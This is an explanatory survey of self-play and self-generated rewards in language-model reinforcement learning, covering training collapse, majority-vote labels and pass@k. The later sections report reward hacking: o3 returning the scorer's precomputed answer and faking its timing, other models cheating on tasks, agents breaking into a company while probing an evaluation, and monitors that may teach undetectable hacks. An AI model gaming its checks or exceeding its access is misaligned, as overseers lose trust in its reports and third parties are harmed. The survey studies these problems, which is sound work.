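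Without the gate, the agreement reward leads the model to give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose nine of the 16 answers are 0, which is wrong, and the other seven all differ, with one of them right. Each 0 earns 9/16, or about 0.56, while the right answer earns 1/16, or about 0.06, so training makes 0 more likely. Eventually all 16 answers are 0 and each earns the maximum of 1. No answer then scores above the group's average, so the reward can't move the model away from 0. In these runs, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy rose to nearly 1.0, the largest possible, within about 200 steps.

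The checked reward failed in Python for a different reason. A program that prints an unordered set of words may list them in a different order each time, so even a perfect solver can't predict the output. Other programs' output depended on how the computer displays decimals. Without the gate, problems like these filled the training pool and made the reward nearly useless.

The artificial language can't produce such problems, and with the checked reward the solver stayed near its starting level there even without the gate. The agreement reward still lowered accuracy, to 0.38 and 0.18. This suggests that the agreement reward is harmful even without ambiguous problems, while the checked reward is harmful only when the environment allows them. The paper's claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore holds for Python but not for the simpler language. The gains in that language are less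 certain than the losses, because each test had only 150 problems and chance could easily move a score by 4 points.

Agreement probably works with the gate on because, when a problem has one definite answer, correct attempts all match while wrong ones differ, so the majority is usually right. The solver never saw the correct answers in these runs, but the system still relied on Python to choose the problems.

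Pu and colleagues found that, with the gate off and the agreement reward on, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used Python's real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. They call this a paradox, and think the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner problems, on which the solver could more easily reach a consensus, right or wrong.

### What a small leak does

The next experiments used the agreement reward and the proposer's own claims, and let a fixed share of the failed programs through the gate. When 5% got through, accuracy on test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between reward and real accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got through, but only 0.004 at 40%.

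This collapse did not show in the average over several kinds of test. At a leak of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so the model appeared to be learning little when in fact it could no longer do the task it was training on.

Pu and colleagues also trained a model with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the model with no leak. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where the same leak was present from the start and did almost no harm. Results may vary widely between runs, so 5% is not a reliable safety limit.

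A strict gate prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practiced on old problems, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the pool. Pu and colleagues blame a shortage of new problems at the right difficulty, since loosening the gate did not help. They suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

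### Proposers that repeat themselves

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found a similar shortage in R-Zero that its repetition measure doesn't detect. R-Zero penalizes similar wording among questions in the same batch, so the Challenger can avoid the penalty by bringing back questions from earlier rounds, or by changing the story and keeping the math. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits becomes one about the wheels of different vehicles, and the Solver practices the same steps again. Li and colleagues found that both kinds of repetition rose while R-Zero's own penalty fell.

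Their version keeps a memory of questions from all earlier rounds. A separate coding model translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and another model turns the program into a list of numbers to compare with earlier ones. The Challenger loses reward for a new question if its program is very similar to an old question's. The Solver also trains on old questions, which make up 30% of its training set.

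With these changes, the 4B model improved for five rounds instead of three. Its math average was 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with R-Zero's 49.1. R-Diverse fixed the repetition but still took its labels from majority votes, which was the other known weakness.

### A guide for the proposer

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposer degenerated in much longer runs, even though wrong labels were not an issue. The experiments were in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used, so a proof checker graded every answer.

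This happened because the reward measured only difficulty. The proposer learned to write theorems with long, convoluted conclusions, often several statements joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the human-derived problems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The proposer was rewarded for these theorems because the solver succeeded on some and failed on others, but the solver learned little of use from them.

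Bailey and colleagues made two changes. First, they gave the system a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. For each one that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer had to write a simpler, related theorem. Second, they added a third role, the Guide. This is a copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for how clearly it is written. The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers:

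$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver proves a theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75. The proposer's reward is then about 0.68 if the Guide score is 0.9, but less than 0.08 if the theorem is tangled and its Guide score is 0.1.

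All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. After 200 rounds, the solver had proved more of the target theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model, which is almost 100 times larger.

The larger model had four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had about 1,600 over the whole run, trained on those same theorems, and got credit for any it proved even once. The result shows that long training can make up for size on a known set of problems, but not that the smaller model had become better at proving theorems in general. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is fairer. Self-play eventually proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved.

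To see which change mattered more, Bailey and colleagues removed them in turn and estimated where each version would level off. Without the Guide, the estimate fell from 67.1% of the targets solved to 65.5%, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about 1.1 points. When the proposer saw no targets and had no Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw the targets but did not train scored between these two results, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote. The targets therefore seem to have mattered more than the Guide, at least over 200 rounds.

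The solver's training method mattered too. With one common algorithm, the solver's attempts at a given theorem became almost identical, so it proved the theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

The Guide also needed human help. Bailey and colleagues watched a long test run, looked for flaws in the theorems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. The Guide did not learn during training, but the researchers expect harder problems to require a Guide that does.

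### What each remedy relies on

Every remedy brings in something from outside the loop:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|
| Data gate (Pu and colleagues) | Problems with no definite answer | A Python executor or another interpreter |
| Memory of old questions (Li and colleagues) | Repetition | Two other models that compare questions |
| Targets and a Guide (Bailey and colleagues) | Needless complexity | Given theorems, Lean, and instructions tuned by people |
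| Quality score (Kuba and colleagues) | Nonsense and reward hacking | A reward model and a checklist written by people |

The experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show which remedy works best. Pu and colleagues expect that a data gate and a Guide would work together, since the gate filters problems before training and the Guide changes the proposer's reward, but they did not test the combination.

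## 2025 and 2026: models that grade themselves, and whether they gain new abilities

Most systems that wrote their own problems still relied on Python, a proof checker or a second model to grade the answers. R-Zero used a vote among the model's own answers. Several teams studied such self-generated rewards separately, on human-written problems with the answer key removed. If these rewards worked without limit, a model could train on any question, even one whose answer nobody knows.

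### A majority vote as the answer key

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. Training uses 32 of the 64. As in R-Zero, each of these earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates the model.

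The table shows accuracy before and after training on each test. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the other two tests are mathematics.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

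Practicing on the test questions gives a model an advantage, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it hadn't practiced on, so it had learned more than the answers to those questions. The method did little for some weaker models. Mistral-Nemo, for example, fell from 0.8% to 0 on the AIME, although it gained 10 points on MATH-500.

The trained models became more accurate than their original majority vote, whose accuracy they would only have matched if they had just learned to repeat its answers. The votes also became more accurate during training, because the system takes a new vote at every step and practice on one question can change the answers to others.

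Even when the label is wrong, most answers can also still get the correct reward. Suppose that 8 of 32 answers agree on a wrong result, which becomes the label, while 4 are right and the other 20 are wrong in different ways. The 20 correctly earn 0, so only 12 of the 32 rewards are mistaken.

### Confidence as the reward

Voting requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence instead, in a method called Intuitor. Before each word or word fragment, a language model assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities $p_i$ are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every option is equally likely, and averages over the answer $o$:

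$$\text{self-certainty}(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

With a vocabulary of only two words, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. GRPO then makes the more confident answers in each group more likely.

Training used 7,500 human-written mathematics problems. The results for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent, were as follows:

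| Reward | MATH-500 | School math (GSM8K) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model's confidence worked slightly less well in mathematics than rewarding correct answers, but better on code, which was not part of the training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues think this is because their reward applies to the whole answer and not only to its result.

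Part of the gain probably comes from the form of the answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored 0.2% on the school problems before training with Intuitor and 71.1% after. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from its own confidence. The base model had been producing repetitive text, and training taught it to write usable answers with knowledge it already had.

### Why these rewards amplify what the model already favors

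Consider a question with two possible answers. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the majority of three attempts is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 60%, the vote is right 64.8% of the time, but if $p$ is 40%, it is right only 35.2% of the time. More attempts widen the gap, to about 95% and 5% with 65 attempts. Voting therefore helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on the others.

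Training repeats this effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens to the share $p$ of attempts that give the majority answer. If training fully optimized the reward in each round, the new share would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With $\beta$ set to 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. If the 60% answer is wrong, the right one falls from 40% to 20%, 8% and 3%.

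As long as the majority answer stays the same, the model ends up always giving the answer it favored at the start. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards. They also show that sharpening doesn't change the relative frequency of different solutions with the same final answer, so a lucky guess and a sound derivation that reach the favored answer become more common by the same factor.

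To see this in practice, they trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was right. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

But training on one problem can affect another. He et al. picked six problems on which the model's most confident answers were mostly wrong. Training on any one of them still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. A more confident model does better wherever the answer it already favored is right, even if it became confident by training on wrong answers. A self-generated reward can therefore improve a test score without adding any information about the subject.

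The method's weakness is that it rewards a wrong answer when that answer is the most common one, which happens more often on hard problems. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), majority voting also discards any useful information in the less common answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a tool can correct a common wrong answer before training rewards it, though the reward then no longer comes only from the model. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that the field still had no formal framework for predicting when majority-vote labels are reliable.

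### When the gains stop

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained models with majority-vote rewards. The models at first improved about as fast as models trained on correct answers, but their performance collapsed after longer training. They had learned to ignore the question and give the same final answer every time, which guarantees a unanimous vote and the maximum reward.

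They suggested stopping early, taking the labels from a fixed earlier version of the model, or starting with easier problems. Stopping early works only if somebody knows when performance has peaked. The reward keeps rising past that point, so finding the peak requires a test with known answers, as it did for R-Zero.

He and colleagues tested how general the problem is. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five self-generated rewards and varied four important settings for each. Nearly every combination first improved the model and then made it worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

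The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and Intuitor's self-certainty declined most slowly.

In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while models trained on 512 or more did. In another test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly every initial vote was wrong. The model grew confident in the wrong answers, yet still improved on two competition tests. The stability of training on few problems helps to explain TTRL's good results, since its test sets are small.

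*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains the surprising harm from more data as a race between two processes. The model settles on an answer to each problem separately, which takes longer the more problems there are. At the same time, training strengthens habits that all the problems share, such as a tendency to give one particular answer, at a speed that doesn't depend on the number of problems. The model therefore settles on separate answers first when there are few problems, but the shared habit takes over when there are many. In experiments, removing the shared component prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again.

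Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. With majority-vote rewards, a Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a related Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions stayed stable throughout. He and colleagues turned this into a test, the Model Collapse Step, which measures when fewer than 1% of the self-generated rewards match the true ones. In seven models it ranged from 14 to 195 steps, and models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as much generated text as a full training run.

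They say it needs no correct answers, but by their own definition, someone must compare the rewards with the true rewards to see when the model has collapsed.

According to He and colleagues, collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. That claim may be too strong, because their longest runs used one small model. The choice of problems can also make a large difference. Pu and colleagues found that the agreement reward stayed stable when a strict filter admitted only problems with one definite answer. But both the theory and the experiments indicate that without such help, the reward eventually stops tracking correctness.

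### Collapse under a correct reward

A correct reward does not guarantee stable training either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the problems and the reward had not changed.

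That was a single run, intended to show the shape of the curve. Lin then ran chains of ten short training runs, each starting where the previous one ended, and saw the same rise and fall with several random seeds and two model sizes. The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. Switching to GRPO raised the 7B model's average accuracy at the end of the chain from 11.8% to 20.7%, but accuracy still fell by about 17 points from the peak to the end of each run. Stopping REINFORCE shortly after the peak gave a similar result, 22.2%.

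According to Lin, training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards, until it loses its broader ability to write code. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the training process can cause a collapse even when the reward is not at fault.

Other experiments suggest better settings can often prevent collapse. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards and was still improving late in the run. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), training remained stable with two methods that graded code by running it, including GRPO, while a model trained against a learned reward model collapsed after about 190 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists common causes of collapse and the first remedy to try for each. For example, if the model's answers become nearly identical, engineers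 can loosen the limit on how much an update may raise an answer's probability. If collapse comes late, they can gradually lower the learning rate during the run.

Lin's result is best read as a warning about unattended training. A correct reward removes one cause of failure, but a person or a well-tested program still has to choose the settings and notice when performance peaks.

### The gap between producing and checking

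A model can learn from its own grades only if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this precise with the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of a model's answers. The model then grades its own answers and keeps those it rates highly, or gives them more weight. If $J(f_{\text{filtered}})$ is the average quality after this step, the gap is

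$$\text{gap} = J(f_{\text{filtered}}) - J(f)$$

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the ones it approves are right. The gap is 15 points, and training on the approved answers can give the model some of that improvement. If the model approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero and the model has nothing to learn from its own grading. The same definition applies to majority voting. In the example with three attempts, the gap is 4.8 points when the model is right 60% of the time and −4.8 points when it is right 40% of the time.

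Song, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap, relative to the room for improvement, grew with the computing power used to train the model before reinforcement learning. They found almost no gap on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Improvement usually stopped after two or three rounds of grading and training.

The gap should be largest where checking is easy. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 17 from 2, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 2 × 5 + 7 is 17 takes one calculation. Their models graded their own solutions and improved more than they did with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own grader and the grades became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered. A base model succeeded with only one of two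 grading prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

### Practicing on easier versions of one problem

Checking is much harder when the model faces a single difficult programming problem and has no tests for it. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) let the model practice on related problems instead. A proposer reads the target problem and writes simpler ones, each with a program that solves it. Python runs that program to produce the expected outputs. A solver trains on the new problems for up to 50 steps before attempting the target.

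One target problem was to find the largest common divisor of certain groups of numbers. The proposer first wrote a problem about finding a number that divides enough elements of a list, then one about counting the elements that each divisor divides. The solver could later combine these steps.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 28 problems that it solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. The method raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points with no way to check solutions to the target problem. It beat a form of majority voting overall, although voting did slightly better when the correct behavior was already the most common among the model's programs. Voting did much worse when that behavior was only the second most common. The method helped even on some problems where the correct behavior ranked third or lower.

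The subtitle, "Scaling without a Verifier", applies only to the target, because Python still checks the practice problems. Practice brought almost no gain on the nine problems that the model originally solved in at most 10% of attempts. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that their method makes a model more consistent at things it can already sometimes do, and that finding solutions almost out of its reach remains an open problem.

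### What pass@k measures

That conclusion raises a broader question, which also concerns training with correct answers. When a model's score rises, has it gained a new ability or only become more reliable? Researchers often use pass@k to investigate this. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

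A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@128 of about 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@k at a large $k$ shows which problems it can solve at all.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 95% of attempts but never solves the second.

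| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

GRPO could produce such a result even with a perfect grader. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. Training on the first problem also changes the model's general habits, possibly including the rare approach that solved the second.

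### Evidence that training mostly adds reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Given enough attempts, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could.

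A model that makes many attempts at a mathematics problem may hit the right number by luck, so Yue, Chen and colleagues read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of them. Luck is a less likely explanation in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests. The researchers also found that models trained on a stronger model's solutions solved problems beyond their original range. This suggests that a model is limited by learning from its own attempts, not by its size.

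*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

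Shao, Li and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in Python code. The model often writes code that it can't run, and its answers tend to be more accurate when it does. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. They think this happens because GRPO's clip, the limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability, slightly favors answers that are already common, which in Qwen's case happened to be the more accurate ones.

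This finding makes many results on self-generated rewards harder to interpret, because so many of them come from Qwen models. A gain on Qwen2.5-Math alone doesn't show that the reward contained useful information. TTRL's gains on Llama are therefore more convincing, though smaller.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

The training runs that Yue, Chen and colleagues examined were fairly short and mostly covered familiar kinds of problem. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried much longer training. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model from becoming too narrow, they penalized it for moving away from a reference policy, which they occasionally replaced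 with a more recent copy of the model.

On many tasks the trained model stayed ahead of the original model at every number of attempts tested, and it solved some puzzles on which the original had failed every time. The gains were largest where the original had been weak. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, pass@k at large $k$ stayed the same or fell, as Yue, Chen and colleagues had found.

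A failure in a few hundred attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, and nobody can know everything that its earlier training included. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem by inventing functions that no model could have seen. Each function changed a string of letters and had a meaningless name. They taught a Llama model what each one did, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly applying two functions in sequence.

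The model learned to do this and could then handle longer sequences than it had practiced, including combinations of functions it had not seen together. Training on single functions did not have this effect. Neither did imitating correct solutions to the same two-function problems, so the reinforcement learning itself mattered. The model also improved at Countdown, a different task, provided it already knew the basic operations. It had learned a general skill of combining steps. The base model's pass@k on the longer sequences was very low, so a few more attempts could not have replaced the training.

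Zhang, Neubig and Yue came closest to settling when each outcome occurs, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen before reinforcement learning. On problems that the earlier training had covered well, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On somewhat harder problems, it raised pass@128 if the models practiced at that level of difficulty. Training on problems far beyond the models' range did not help. The models were small and the problems artificial, so the exact boundaries may not carry over to large systems.

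### How both sets of results can hold

The two sets of experiments mostly tested different situations. Yue, Chen and colleagues used problems where the base models already had most of the knowledge they needed, and training made the models apply it more reliably. ProRL and the string experiments included tasks that the starting models could almost never complete, though they could do the individual steps.

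Making individual steps more reliable can produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and even pass@128 is practically zero. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the 20-step problem 36% of the time. Whether this looks like a new ability or only better reliability depends on whether success is measured on the whole problem or per step.

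A language model also gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so "the base model could already do it" is always true if $k$ can be arbitrarily large. A more useful test is whether the model could find the solution in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, at least for tasks that combine skills it already has. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning can supply a basic skill or fact that the model lacks.

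The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from training with correct rewards. In ProRL and the string experiments, programs or known answers determined what was right, so training could reward even a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in 50 tries, a large enough batch will probably contain a correct answer to reward. A majority vote would mark that answer wrong and train the model away from it whenever a wrong answer was more common.

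## What human designers still specify

To train with correct rewards, people have to write the rewards or collect the answers used to compute them. This is difficult because a reward is only a proxy for what people want. Training reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, including behavior the designer never considered.

### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average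 than human players.

Rewards along the way make learning easier when the final result comes late. Designers call this reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In that case, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and rewards only changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

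Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, so there is no discounting, and the potential counts how many tenths of the course the boat has completed. Moving from the third tenth to the fourth earns 1 point, and moving back loses it, so a full circle earns nothing. If the boat is instead rewarded for hitting targets, a circle with three targets worth 1 point each earns 3 points. If the whole course had 20 targets, seven circles would earn 21 points, more than the 20 for finishing the race.

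Potential-based rewards close this loophole, but they only preserve the designer's original objective, so a person still has to specify that the goal is to finish the race.

### Reward hacking by o3

Unlike the boat program, which had no concept of a race, language models can usually describe what their users want, but some cheat anyway. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI testing organization METR, documents this in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring software compared the program's output with a known correct result. o3's program found the result that the scorer had already computed and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly.

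How often o3 cheated depended on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, though it may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* lists 39 cases in 128 runs, or 30%. These include all 21 runs of a task that required speeding up a script. METR suspects that o3 cheated more often on RE-Bench because the model can read the entire scoring function, but those tasks may also be harder.

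METR then added instructions to the task on which o3 always cheated and counted how often its first response contained a plan to hack the score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results, which come from 20 runs per prompt:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
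| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With so few runs, most of these differences could be due to chance, but no instruction came close to solving the problem. o3 had understood the request. When METR showed it the plan from the graphics-chip task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so it had probably learned the habit earlier, in similar training environments.

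Newer models still cheat. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on some METR tasks in early 2026. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often overall. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

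### Penalizing shortcuts during training

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found that changing the reward worked much better than changing the instructions. The team trained its Qwen-Turbo model to fix bugs in real software projects, rewarding it for passing each project's tests. The team had already removed later versions of the code, which contained the fix, and cut internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but 4.3% of runs still found an existing solution and copied it. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training on test results alone would tend to encourage copying.

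The team added a monitor that checked every command, file and network request in a run and lowered the reward for suspicious shortcuts. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reviewed recent runs for new kinds of shortcut, which the team added to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three sets of test problems. Each total is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Outcome | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
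|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Shortcut detected, passed or not | 37.8% | 1.3% |

Without the monitor, honest performance fell sharply late in training while the test results still looked good, so anyone who looked only at the total would have chosen the worse model.

These figures may understate the cheating, though, because the monitor that shaped the training also measured the results, and any shortcut it failed to detect counts as a legitimate success. METR had warned a year earlier that punishing detected hacks may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggested instead using the monitor to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring software. The Qwen Team's regular updates make undetected cheating harder, but they can't rule it out.

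### Rubrics, model judges and users

Tests show whether a program works, but not whether a web page looks good or an answer is tactful. For such tasks, designers often write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model score each attempt against it. The principles in Constitutional AI served a similar purpose. *The Verification Horizon* compares three common graders:

| Grader | Cheap enough for training | Captures what people want | Hard to exploit |
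|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Yes | Only a small part | Mostly |
| Model as judge | Yes | Largely | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The Qwen Team's rubrics for web pages gave each of 671 tasks a checklist of about 26 items, on matters such as function, content and layout. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Errors on single pages can average out in a ranking, but reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, so a judge that ranks models well may still give poor rewards.

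The model also learned to exploit these judges. When they were given only the code and screenshots of a page, the model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team then had software click, scroll and fill in forms in a real browser, and the judge scored the results along with the code. Code length stayed stable, and test scores rose further than with the other judges.

A reward model meant to represent its designers' wishes can also reward things they never asked for. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained one to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of ChatGPT's answers to train later models, which also mentioned them often.

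Users can judge whether an assistant did what they wanted, but they seldom give it a score. The Qwen Team therefore took its training signal from replies that engineers wrote during their normal work. It collected 125,528 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers in the company, and had a model classify each of the engineers' replies. "No, revert it" counts as negative, for example. After the first request in a session, 20% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people usually move on when the work is good. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal tests, by 13.3 points on one of them.

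### Who builds the practice tasks

A coding agent needs a task, a working copy of the software and a way to check the result. The Qwen Team produces these automatically from changes to public projects. The process splits each change into the repair and its tests, then restores the faulty version of the project. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. If they don't, an AI agent tries to correct the setup.

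This saves people from writing each task, but many of the tasks are bad. Some instructions are only a few words long or refer to private discussions the agent can't read. Some tests check something unrelated to the request, or require the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake. An agent that solves such a task correctly may get no reward.

The team built another agent to filter the tasks and compared its judgments with human ones. The most thorough version, which was given examples and the original repair, had an F1 score of 91 out of 100 for recognizing clear instructions and 81 for recognizing tests that matched them. F1 combines how many of the agent's positive judgments are right with how many of the good cases it finds. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

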